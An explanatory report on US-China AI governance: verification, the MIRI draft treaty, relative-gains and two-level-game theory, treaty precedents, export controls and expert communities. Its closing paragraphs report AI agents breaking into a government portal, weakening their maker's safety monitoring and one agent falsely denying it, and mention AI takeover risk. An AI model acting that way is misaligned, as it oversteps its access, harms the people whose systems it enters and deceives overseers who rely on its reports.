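| Declared training runs | Compare computer logs with chip inventories; send inspectors | Yes, with access to the building | May expose company and military secrets |
| Chips that report or limit their own use | Tamper-proof hardware and cryptographic records | Not reliably | Owners may find ways round it |

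The 2024 survey by Wasil, Reed and colleagues sorts ten verification methods by how much help they need from the country being checked. A rival can use satellites, energy data and whistleblowers without that country's permission. Inspections require its consent, and chips that report on themselves require new rules. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that many of the ideal technical methods were not yet feasible, but they remained hopeful because physical inspections can often replace those methods. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, also say that some of their proposals, especially those that modify chips, are not ready for use.

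Human inspectors can make up for missing technology, but rivals fear admitting them more than any other kind of check. The same cluster of chips may train a chatbot one week and analyse intelligence the next. An inspector checking the size of a training run could learn how the country's best laboratory works and how quickly the state could put its computers to military use.

Daley wants instruments that measure only what the two sides have agreed to check and let the inspected country see what was recorded, much as the sensor outside the missile factory did. Researchers have shown how to reduce leaks of other information in six narrow tasks, but not against a hostile state. Better AI also helps both inspectors and spies. A rival could store years of routine reports on chip use, then use a more capable model to infer how often a laboratory runs experiments.

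### The MIRI draft agreement

The most detailed proposal is the draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. It measures training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, and MIRI's *Summary* gives the limits.

| Operations used | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| More than 10²³ to train an existing model further | Banned |
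| More than 10²⁴ in any training | Banned |

These limits are strict enough that nobody could train another model with as much computation as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using the models they already had.

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move into a monitored building. A developer planning a training run in the middle range would report its code, its data and the expected number of operations to an international agency. On-site American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run, and the agency could pause it. Members could request short-notice "challenge" inspections, whistleblowers would get protected channels for reporting violations, and both countries would keep using their spies. A country could leave the agreement on 12 months' notice.

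To protect secrets, the agency's staff would examine data under supervision in the developer's building. That might satisfy a company, but an intelligence agency that owns more than 16 such chips would be much harder to persuade. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that checking could leak sensitive information, but they think the risk is worth taking because they consider superintelligence far more dangerous. A government that puts the chance of disaster much lower would have less reason to accept that risk.

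The draft also has a weakness in how it approves challenge inspections. A council made up at first of the United States and China must approve them unanimously, so either country could apparently block an inspection on its own territory. A refusal would at least warn the other country that something might be wrong.

### Better algorithms, hidden clusters and open models

Even 16 chips could become a risk as algorithms improve. If each manages 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about half of what an H100 can do in theory, they need four years to reach the ban at 10²⁴ operations. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of ability to a third every year. After four years of such progress, the same 16 chips could take 18 days to match a model trained with 10²⁴ operations using today's algorithms.

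Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts regularly lower the limits, based on tests of what models can do with less computing power. But each reduction would bring smaller computers under the rules, eventually including those in people's homes. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. Their MIRI draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training, though they admit that restricting such research is normally a bad idea.

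The draft estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, few enough to track through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. This is its least convincing part. Biopreparat employed tens of thousands, and Western governments still needed defectors to learn what it was doing. An algorithm also needs no factory, and someone can memorize it and take it elsewhere. If AI systems come to do most of the research themselves, watching human researchers will reveal even less.

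Hidden clusters are a smaller problem by themselves. A cluster of a thousand H100s, which would cost around $30 million, could reach the compute threshold in the MIRI ban in about 23 days. In a year it could perform 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, but by 2025 developers had already trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵, beginning with GPT-4. A state using today's methods could not overtake the leaders with a cluster of that size. It would need much better algorithms or a much larger cluster, which would be harder to hide. It could also split a training run among several sites, and inspectors would then have to work out which pieces belonged together.

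Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are harder to control because inspections can't recall the copies. The MIRI draft limits training, so people could keep running any model they had already copied. They could also modify it without permission using up to 10²² operations, which 16 chips can perform in about two weeks. Scher and colleagues concede that once a model can do catastrophic harm just by running, governments would have to control its use as well as its training, with more invasive measures. That point may be near for cyberattacks, since Kimi K3 has already completed a simulated attack on a company network. Daley adds that some models gain new abilities without further training when they get more computing time to work on a problem.

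An agreement on large training runs could therefore restrain the next generation of models much better than the present one. Such an agreement would be easier if it required less of each country. Daley considers a rule that would let countries carry out large runs as long as they declared them in advance. Both sides would then get warning of a sudden advance. But a country that expected a lasting victory from its lead would still have little reason to give that warning.

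### Who decides whether the evidence is enough?

Inspectors can detect a violation without being able to stop it. Wasil (2024) points out in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* that the IAEA can inspect and report but cannot punish. International chemical weapons inspectors also depend on governments to impose penalties. After they found Syria in violation, Russia used its position on the Security Council to block stronger penalties. In an AI agreement between the United States and China, the injured side would have to respond by itself. It would also have to respond quickly, because discovering a forbidden training run after the developer has copied the finished model would be too late.

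Governments also have to decide how much doubt about compliance they will accept, and opponents of an agreement can exploit any that remains. During the test ban debates, scientists realised that a country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. This was difficult to do, but opponents of a ban treated the possibility alone as a reason to reject one. An American senator could likewise oppose an AI agreement on the grounds that the other side might hide a data centre.

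Scientists from rival countries reduced some of the doubt about nuclear tests by working together before their governments agreed. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and trying out methods that later went into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley wants similar joint trials for AI, but in short cycles that might begin unofficially. American and Chinese engineers could start in a test data centre that holds no secrets, with one team hiding a training run and the other trying to find it.

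## Do opposed goals for development block agreement?

Inspectors can check whether a country is keeping to a limit on AI, but two rival governments must first agree on the limit, which is hard when one of them is ahead. Suppose American developers lead Chinese ones by eight months, as CAISI estimated in April, and both governments want to restrain AI.

| Rule | What happens to the American lead | Who is likely to object |
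|---|---|---|
| Both stop now | It stays at eight months' worth of progress | China |
| Both stop at today's American level | It disappears after eight months | United States |
| Both continue at half speed | It stays the same size, but China needs 16 months to cover it | China |

The first two rules cap the world's best model at the same level, so they protect people about equally well. They differ mainly in how far ahead or behind each country is relative to the other. As with emission allowances, each government can call the rule it prefers the fair one.

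### How much a rival's gain matters

In 1988 the political scientist Joseph Grieco argued that governments sometimes turn down a deal that would benefit them because the other side would benefit more. A partner may later become an enemy and use its gains against them. Grieco expressed the value of a deal to a state as

*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*)

*V* is the state's own gain, *W* is its partner's, and *k* measures how much the state minds a gap between them. If a deal is worth 4 to the United States and 6 to China, its value to Washington is 4 − 2*k*. At *k* = 0.5 the value is 3, so Washington signs. At *k* = 3 it is −2, so Washington refuses, although the deal would have left the United States better off. Grieco expected *k* to be larger between enemies than between allies. But in a study of American and European trade rules from the 1970s, he concluded that even allies had resisted some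 rules for fear that the other side's companies would gain more.

Duncan Snidal replied in 1991 that the fear of a rival gaining more should matter much less when there are more than two states. Suppose a deal is worth 4 to A and 6 to B. With no other states, A falls 2 behind its only rival. With one other state looking on, A falls 2 behind B but moves 4 ahead of the onlooker, an average gain of 1 on the others. With eight onlookers, the average is more than 3. If A refuses, it also risks B making the deal with another state. This is encouraging for treaties among many countries but less so for AI, which has two leaders, because Snidal accepted that relative gains matter most between two states.

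Robert Powell, also writing in 1991, thought the important question was what the side that gained more could do with its advantage. Suppose B's larger gain would let it win a war and seize 5 from A. If B would lose 7 in the fighting, it won't attack, and A keeps its 4. If B would lose only 3, it attacks, and A ends up with −1. In the second case A should refuse the deal, even if it doesn't mind B's larger gain in itself.

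Powell's version seems to fit AI best. Two countries with nuclear weapons can't conquer each other without huge losses, so each should be able to tolerate a rival's lead of a few months in coding tools. A lead that let one side find the other's missile submarines or disable its command network would be much more frightening. Neither government knows whether AI will make either possible. Their dispute over who may develop what is therefore partly about military facts that nobody has established, and it could ease or worsen as they learn more.

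### What can pass at home

Even a president who is content with a deal has to get it accepted at home. In 1988 Robert Putnam described diplomacy as a two-level game, in which negotiators bargain with foreign counterparts at one table and with their own legislators, officials and interest groups at another. Putnam called the agreements that would pass at home a government's "win-set", and two governments can agree only where their win-sets overlap.

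Suppose China offers to limit its largest training runs in return for American chips. Chinese leaders need at least 100,000 chips a year to persuade their companies and generals to accept the limit, and Congress would tolerate up to 200,000. Any number in between would be acceptable to both sides. If a newly elected Congress would tolerate only 50,000, no deal is possible, even though neither president has changed his mind.

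A small win-set can also help a negotiator. A president who can truthfully say that Congress will accept no more than 120,000 may get a better deal. But if both sides have this little room to compromise, there can easily be no deal that both would accept. That happened at Kyoto, where the Senate would accept no treaty without commitments from developing countries, which refused to make any.

Unequal limits have also caused trouble in arms control. SALT I allowed the Soviet Union more missile launchers than the United States, partly because the Americans had more bombers and warheads. In 1972, Senator Henry Jackson persuaded Congress to ask that any later treaty not leave the United States with lower limits, and SALT II set equal ones. An AI agreement that gave China a higher cap or a later deadline would probably meet similar opposition in Congress.

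Putnam's main example, the 1978 Bonn summit, was more hopeful. West Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies, and the United States promised to let its oil price rise to the world level. Some people in each government already wanted their country's measures but could not get them through alone, and the foreign promises strengthened their case. American and Chinese officials who want compulsory AI safety tests might welcome a similar exchange of promises. Outsiders can't easily judge how many such officials China has, because most of its domestic bargaining happens in private.

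### Three unequal treaties

The Montreal Protocol and the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave states different duties, and nearly every state joined both. Kyoto also gave states different duties, but its failure is weak evidence that rivals should insist on equal ones.

| | Montreal Protocol | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Kyoto Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who got easier terms | Developing countries | Five nuclear-weapon states | Developing countries |
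| Did those terms end? | Yes, after a ten-year delay | No | The text set no date |
| Who bore the cost | Rich countries, which cut first and paid into a fund | Mainly the other states, which gave up the bomb | Rich countries, which had to cut their own emissions |
| How large were the favoured states? | Large populations, but low CFC use | The strongest military powers | China would soon be the largest emitter |
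| Did the main rivals get similar terms? | Largely | Yes | No: China had no target |

An exemption with no end date does the most harm when the exempt states are growing. Suppose rich countries cause 90 units of harm a year and poor countries cause 10. The rich countries halve their harm within ten years and hold it there, while the poor countries' harm doubles every ten years. After the first decade, the total is 65. If the poor countries then freeze their harm, the total stays at 65. If it keeps doubling, the total reaches 125 after 30 years, more than at the start. The Montreal Protocol ruled this out by giving poor countries a fixed delay, but the Kyoto Protocol set no date for their exemption to end.

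The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the awkward case, because it let the most powerful countries in the world keep their nuclear weapons with no deadline for giving them up. Other states accepted it largely because each was safer if its neighbours had no bomb. Several, such as West Germany and Japan, also had American protection. The non-nuclear states kept some leverage because the treaty originally ran for only 25 years. In 1995 its members made it permanent, and in return the nuclear-weapon states agreed to finish negotiating a test ban treaty by 1996.

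India never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because it objected to a rule that let China have nuclear weapons but not India. A dispute over fairness can keep an important country out of a treaty permanently, even when the treaty works fairly well for its members.

The two superpowers accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty partly because it treated them alike, whereas the Kyoto Protocol set a target for American industry and none for a fast-growing competitor. For an AI agreement, whether the two main rivals have the same duties probably matters more than whether all countries do. An agreement could give Washington and Beijing the same rights and put stricter limits on everyone else, as the "NPT+" proposal would. But China has been telling the rest of the world for three years that it opposes such an arrangement.

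### What the two governments want from AI

In *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House describes the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence" and promises that winning will bring prosperity and security. The plan calls for American companies to sell allies complete AI systems, from chips to applications, and for the government to counter Chinese influence in international bodies and prevent adversaries from "free-riding on our innovation and investment".

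The White House uses the term "free rider" in an unusual way, to mean a country that profits from American inventions. In the ozone and climate talks, it meant a country that let others make the cuts. Under the White House's definition, Chinese progress counts as a problem whether or not it is dangerous.

American officials have since become more openly hostile to global AI rules. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, told a summit in June 2026 that governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). In September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution", as Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports. Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, told the Security Council that there was no case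 for pausing development, according to Anadolu Agency.

China presents its aims for AI as development. In the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), its foreign ministry says that every country has an equal right to build and benefit from AI, whatever its size, strength or political system. The ministry opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries, and disruption of the supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". The last phrase plainly refers to American export controls, though the ministry names no country. It also wants rich countries to help poor ones catch up, and it supports creating an international AI institution within the United Nations.

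China issued its *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published by Xinhua, three days after the American plan. It says that AI can be an "international public good". The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* contrasts this with the American plan, in which partners appear mostly as customers or obstacles.

The Chinese position is more generous in tone, but China is behind in chips and needs foreign technology, so it also has an interest in calling access to that technology a right.

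The two governments are closer on AI's hazards than on their goals for its development. The White House wants federal experts to test leading models for cyberattacks and for help with biological or chemical weapons, and wants allies to adopt common screening of orders for synthetic DNA. China's foreign ministry wants AI to remain under human control and out of the hands of terrorists. Neither country has to give up its larger ambitions to pursue these aims.

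In 2024 China co-sponsored an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted on 21 March, and the United States backed a Chinese resolution on helping countries build their AI capacity, which the Assembly adopted on 1 July. The two resolutions overlap a good deal, since the American one also covers development and the gap between rich and poor countries. But neither is binding, and both leave out military AI, so each government could support the other's goals without giving anything up.

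### Computing power for poorer countries

Most countries have no leading AI companies to restrain. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a study from Fudan University in Shanghai, explains what these countries want. Cai and Guan count about 260 data centres in all of Africa, less than 6 percent of the American total. The number of data centres is a rough measure of computing power, because one large centre can outperform a hundred small ones, but the gap in computing power is probably even wider.

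Developing countries do not form a single bloc on AI. Cai and Guan put most members of the African Union in a group that wants AI mainly for development. India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates want control over their own technology and rules, while small island states depend heavily on rules that others write. Cai and Guan expect these countries to cooperate on particular demands, such as affordable computing power, open models, data in local languages and AI for public services. Cai and Guan also propose an international fund for training and equipment, and argue that a government gains little from being included in negotiations if it can't evaluate a model or buy computing time.

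China has offered these countries a new organization to join. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 states, including China, signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says its purpose is to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Russia and South Africa were among the founders, but no major Western economy was, according to Lingua Sinica's *AI Governance Agreement*. Seven more countries signed on 31 July. Xinhua reported that China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November and that the foreign ministry then put the number of founding members at 38.

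WAICO's main functions are to harmonise technical standards, help different systems work together and support open-source AI, according to the RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states. None of these would limit anyone's AI, so WAICO is rather like the ozone fund without the ozone treaty, offering help without requiring restraint in return.

The help is also modest so far. China has promised developing countries 5,000 places for training and research over five years, or about 1,000 a year for countries that hold most of the world's population. In Asia Times (2026), the Pakistani analyst Bilal Habib Qazi says he thinks the offer meets a real need, but he wants to see whether the places and the promised cooperation centres are actually provided.

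Developing countries' interests conflict with one important kind of limit, restrictions on open models. A poor country can download a capable Chinese model and adapt it to its own languages, but a criminal can download the same model. Restricting open models would reduce that danger, but it would also take away poorer countries' cheapest way to get AI. China, which calls for open-source AI in its 2023 initiative and produces most of the best open models, would lose influence and customers.

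### Export controls as a quarrel over development

Since October 2022, American companies have needed a licence to sell China AI chips above set performance levels, or much of the equipment for making them. The rules also cover many chips that foreign factories, including those in Taiwan, make with American technology. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) traces the controls to Trump's first term and notes that the Biden administration expanded them four times.

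Trump withdrew a Biden rule that would have limited chip sales to much of the world, and promoted exports to friendly countries instead (CNAS, 2025). But the White House's Action Plan also proposed closing gaps in the controls on China by restricting components of chipmaking machines as well as whole machines, using location checks built into chips to find smuggled chips, and threatening tariffs against allies that filled orders the United States had refused.

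China wants Washington to lift its chip controls, which Beijing regards as an attempt to stop China's development. An American official can reply that the controls are a defence measure, since the same chips can train a medical model or a weapon. Both descriptions are accurate. The White House itself wants to withhold computing power from adversaries because it enables both "economic dynamism and novel military capabilities".

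There are good reasons why Washington won't lift its chip export controls in exchange for Chinese restraint. A chip works for years after it is sold, while Beijing could abandon a promise about safety the next day, and American officials might not find out. More chips would also help Chinese companies train the models that an agreement was supposed to limit. The ozone treaty's members made a similar exchange when they paid China and India to join, but their fund paid for factories to switch to safer chemicals, so each payment reduced the hazard.

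Renting computing power would avoid part of this problem. A Chinese company could use American chips in a third country, and the chips' owner could cut off the company's access if China broke the agreement. But the United States restricted this kind of access in November.

The United States has, however, been willing to relax its export controls on chips. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. His administration could presumably also relax the controls in return for progress on safety, if it valued safety as much as revenue. It is less certain that Beijing would accept chips as its side of the bargain. Earlier in 2025, Chinese regulators had discouraged companies from buying the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip that Washington had just allowed back on sale, because the regulators wanted companies to rely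 on Chinese suppliers. China may want an end to American control over its chip supply, which buying more American chips would not achieve.

### What American and Chinese documents have in common

Public speeches may exaggerate the disagreement, because governments use them to win support abroad. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore mainly studied documents written for domestic readers and left out international declarations. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including laws, official standards, draft laws by scholars and papers from AI companies. Bilingual researchers read each document line by line and sorted 430 passages by the risk or governance method they concerned. Two authors then independently rated how far the countries agreed on each topic and resolved their differences by discussion.

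| Agreement | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; systems nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Testing, including simulated attacks; outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks |
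| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; liability; trial schemes; limits on data or computing power |

The strongest agreement concerns ordinary product safety. An unreliable chatbot in Shanghai does little harm to anyone in Chicago, so China and the United States can agree about it without having much to negotiate. Siddiqui and colleagues would assign product safety to technical standards bodies, which is reasonable.

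The United States and China agree only moderately on the hazards that cross borders. Both mention chemical and biological weapons, but American officials ask how much a model adds to what an attacker could already do, while one Chinese testing body listed hazardous chemicals as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. A Chinese standard mentioned AI-made chemical and biological weapons in early 2024, but a later draft dropped the reference. The researchers found some Chinese concern about systems that copy themselves or evade human control, and found much more American discussion of such systems. Both countries want to prevent the theft of model weights, the files that contain a trained model, although each presumably sees the other as a likely thief.

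The two countries are least alike on limits on data or computing power, which are in the bottom row. These limits would restrain both countries more than the other methods, and a cap on frontier training would depend on them.

The American half of the study is out of date because it relies heavily on Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Some of the differences may also come from the choice of documents, since 13 of the Chinese documents came from companies, compared with three of the American ones. The researchers did not measure how consistently different people would sort the same passage. They also compared only views of risk and regulation, so two governments could score well on every topic while each still wanted to beat the other in developing AI.

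### Britain's attempt at a common text

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants to bring the two governments and the larger developing countries into one agreement. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham hopes to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
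- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public, in science and medicine for example, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

These four choices are sensible if the aim is to avoid the quarrel over development. None sets a cap, ranks countries or requires anyone to stop. A country months behind could accept all four and keep catching up, and the United States could accept them and keep its lead. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain needs the support of both Washington and Beijing. Independent checks will be the hardest of the four for either government to accept, for the same reasons that rivals fear inspectors.

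China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa are all G20 members that helped to found WAICO. They want computing power, training and an end to technological barriers, and Burnham's list includes none of these. Because the G20 decides by consensus, any of the five could block agreement until it gets them. Britain could fairly easily add money for training and equipment. But if China also asks for a sentence against "unilateral coercive measures", as it did in 2023, the Americans will almost certainly refuse to sign.

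## Must a disaster or settled science come first?

The nuclear, ozone and climate records only partly support the view that no serious agreement on AI will come until a disaster happens or the evidence becomes overwhelming. Many people hold this view because governments that disagree about fairness may still act together if they are frightened enough or if the science leaves little doubt.

### Agreements before the Cuban Missile Crisis

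McGuire writes that American and Soviet nuclear negotiations "produced zero substantive results until the Cuban Missile Crisis", then led to the hotline and the test ban treaty within nine months of the crisis. McGuire argues that the crisis gave leaders on both sides a sense of responsibility that Chinese leaders have never had reason to develop.

The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, so the claim that a crisis had to come first is wrong if taken literally. Both countries joined the new International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957 and paused their nuclear tests in 1958. In December 1959, they and ten other countries signed the Antarctic Treaty.

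No close call with war led to the Antarctic Treaty. Scientists from its twelve original members had worked together in Antarctica in 1957 and 1958, and their governments wanted the research to continue without a fight over who owned the land. The treaty reserves the continent for peaceful purposes and bans military bases, manoeuvres, weapons tests, nuclear explosions and the dumping of radioactive waste. The original members can send observers to any station at any time. The Soviet Union called this kind of inspection spying at home but accepted it in Antarctica, and American observers visited Soviet stations there in 1964.

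McGuire could fairly reply that the testing pause collapsed and that, before the Cuban crisis of October 1962, no treaty had limited anything either superpower badly wanted. But the 1963 test ban also limited little that either badly wanted, and the two countries did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972, so any effect the crisis had on that agreement took ten years.

A scare can also wreck negotiations. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane two weeks before a summit in Paris where the leaders had planned to discuss a test ban, and the summit collapsed.

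China had its own nuclear scare in 1969, when Chinese and Soviet troops fought on their border, Soviet officials hinted at an attack on China's nuclear sites, and Chinese leaders left Beijing for fear of a strike. China responded by digging shelters and improving relations with the United States, not by seeking limits on nuclear weapons. After an AI disaster, Chinese leaders might likewise look for ways to protect themselves, such as building better AI, instead of seeking limits on it.

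### What the ozone negotiators knew

The ozone hole is the usual example of a discovery that forced governments to act. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* describes the Montreal Protocol as "spurred on" by it. The timing makes this plausible. According to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), scientists reported the hole in May 1985, 19 months before formal talks began.

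But the negotiators did not know what had caused the ozone hole. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later told the Senate that most scientists considered it an anomaly, because it did not fit their models and might have had natural causes. Those models predicted no worldwide ozone loss for at least twenty years at existing levels of emissions. According to Benedick (2005), no one had measured an increase in the harmful radiation reaching the ground either. The few measurements available showed a decrease.

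The negotiators relied on forecasts instead. UNEP, the United Nations' environment agency, brought experts together to compare computer models of what different cuts would do to the ozone layer. The results depended heavily on guesses about the future. The projected harm to health was 90 percent greater if CFC emissions were assumed to grow by 2.5 percent a year rather than 1.2 percent.

Proof that CFCs had caused the ozone hole came in March 1988, six months after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and they then moved quickly to strengthen the treaty, as Benedick recounts. The hole was probably a "vivid backdrop" to the talks, as Physics Today's *The Antarctic ozone hole* calls it, and it must have made the danger easier to explain to voters and ministers. But the United States had banned most CFC sprays in 1978 and in 1983 proposed that other countries do the same, before anyone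 had reported a hole.

The deadlock over climate change continued even as the science became firmer. In 1995 the IPCC found a discernible human influence on the climate, yet in 1997 the Kyoto negotiators left developing countries without targets. In 2007 the IPCC called warming unequivocal and very likely due mostly to human activity. In 2009 the leaders at Copenhagen accepted the goal of staying below 2°C but offered pledges too small to meet it.

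### How experts shape what governments want

Scientists' influence might explain the Montreal Protocol if neither proof nor disaster does. The political scientist Peter Haas started from the problem that officials facing a highly technical danger may not know their own country's interests. They ask specialists, and if the specialists agree, their account of the danger influences the goals the officials choose. Some specialists may then get posts in ministries and international agencies, where their influence can last.

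Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, defined an "epistemic community" as a group of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy they want to promote. In the companion article *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, Haas (1992) drew on more than 35 interviews to trace how atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials supplied governments and companies with information and helped them write their policies. Most importantly, they influenced the United States and DuPont, and this changed the choices open to every other government and producer.

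Nuclear strategy is a stronger test of the theory, because the experts had to persuade an enemy. Nobody had seen a war between two nuclear powers, so American scientists and strategists had to rely on theories and models. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, argues that the American government adopted their ideas about arms control, which spread to the Soviet Union and became part of the ABM Treaty of 1972. If so, the two rivals came to share an understanding of nuclear war without having fought one.

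Sceptics reply that governments follow expert advice when it suits them. In 1967 American leaders told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that missile defences were dangerous, and he rejected the idea. By 1972 the United States had begun building its own missile defences, which gave Moscow a practical reason to want limits. Sunstein likewise credits the Montreal Protocol's success mainly to what the United States stood to gain. Climate scientists were at least as well organised as ozone scientists, but the US Senate still opposed the kind of treaty that followed from the Berlin talks.

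Haas concedes that the distribution of power limits how far experts can influence states, and cites a study of postwar economic planning in which experts could agree only on matters away from the main political fights. Adler and Haas (1992), in *Las comunidades epistémicas, el orden mundial*, add that cooperation may depend on whether states use their power to support the experts' ideas. Grundmann (1998), in *The strange success of the Montreal Protocol*, finds that neither expert consensus nor a chemical company's search for profit adequately explains the ozone treaty by itself.

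Experts probably have the most influence before a government has decided what it wants. The Reagan administration was still divided over CFCs in 1987, so a good study could change its position. By 1997 the Senate had already decided its position on Kyoto, so experts were less likely to change it.

### A game about danger at an unknown point

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg used a laboratory game to study why governments might agree that a catastrophe is possible and still do too little to avoid it. They recruited 400 students in Germany and put them in groups of ten.

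Each player in a group of ten had €11 to spend on poker chips, which represented emissions cuts, and another €20 that they could not spend. The first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the next ten cost €1 each. For every chip contributed, all ten players received 5 cents. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, each player lost €15, or in some groups a random amount between €10 and €20. Before contributing, the players proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, but neither was binding.

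Twenty groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips, and 18 of them avoided the disaster. Knowing how much they stood to lose made no significant difference. The other twenty knew only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200 chips, with every value equally likely, and none of them avoided the disaster.

The difference comes from what a player gains or loses by holding back a chip. If the group has contributed exactly 150 chips and the threshold is known to be 150, a player who holds back one €1 chip saves 95 cents, after giving up the 5-cent payment, but loses €15, so nobody should hold back. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, one chip changes the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the player, so the player gains by holding back. But the chip would have been worth €2 to the group as a whole, counting the 5-cent payments, which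 makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

By the same arithmetic, buying the extra chip pays only if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 chips (15 ÷ 0.95). Barrett and Dannenberg tested this with narrower ranges and ten groups in each condition in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014).

| Threshold, in chips | Value of one more €1 chip to its buyer, in lower risk | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
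|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15, if the group is one chip short | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The last column matters for treaties because it shows that similar people kept their pledges only when doing so was in their interest. In the 2012 study, groups that knew the size of the loss but were uncertain of the threshold for avoiding it proposed an average of 166 chips, pledged about 158 and gave 77. Governments behaved similarly at Copenhagen.

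The players were students with equal wealth who faced equal losses and made one anonymous decision for a few euros. States have unequal wealth and face unequal losses, make repeated decisions that others can identify as theirs, answer to voters and companies, and can watch and punish each other for years. A laboratory game can show that an incentive changes people's behaviour when little else differs, but not how large that incentive is in world politics. The ozone negotiators had no known threshold either, and they succeeded because cuts were worth making anyway and the treaty penalised countries that stayed out.

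In the theory, how wide the range must be before cooperation should fail depends on the size of the loss and the price of a chip, but not on the number of players. This is discouraging for AI because two countries bargaining alone would face the same problem as ten, unless they used their closer view of each other to punish defection. AI researchers also can't say, even within a narrow range, how capable a system must be before people lose control of it.

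### The evidence on AI in 2026

American and Chinese specialists already read some of the same evidence. More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the International AI Safety Report. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing cites its latest edition on two dangers, AI-assisted cyberattacks and the misuse of biology. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Xiao writes that many experts on both sides have similar concerns, including loss of control.

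Leading researchers from China and the West discuss the technical risks of AI at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that began in October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, they agreed in writing on five red lines, which included AI systems that copy themselves and the use of AI to develop weapons. In Shanghai in July 2025, they discussed AI systems that deceive people.

These researchers seem to be starting to form the kind of network Haas described, but they have less influence. Yaqi Li writes in China Focus that the Americans who attend such meetings seldom work with the security analysts who advise Congress. Chinese researchers are closer to their government, so foreigners find it harder to tell whether they are giving their own opinions.

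Experts also disagree about the danger. According to Forbes Australia, Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, said in November 2026 that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. That same month Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argued that people and organisations adapt slowly and that this will determine how quickly AI has its effects. They do not assume that automating AI research with AI will lead to superintelligence. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Yann LeCun, another leading researcher, disagree on whether today's large models can lead to human-level general intelligence.

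AI researchers share some values and a few policy aims, but they do not yet agree about cause and effect as the ozone scientists did. They also have no agreed test for when a model is too dangerous.

There is more direct evidence than there was a year or two ago. By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of misbehaviour by its AI agents, according to Fortune. In June one of the agents broke into an Australian government portal for health insurance data. On 20 October the company described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of those agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI said this might be harmless persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation, ABC News reported. These cases prove that agents sometimes get past their makers' controls, but not that a more capable agent would be impossible to stop.

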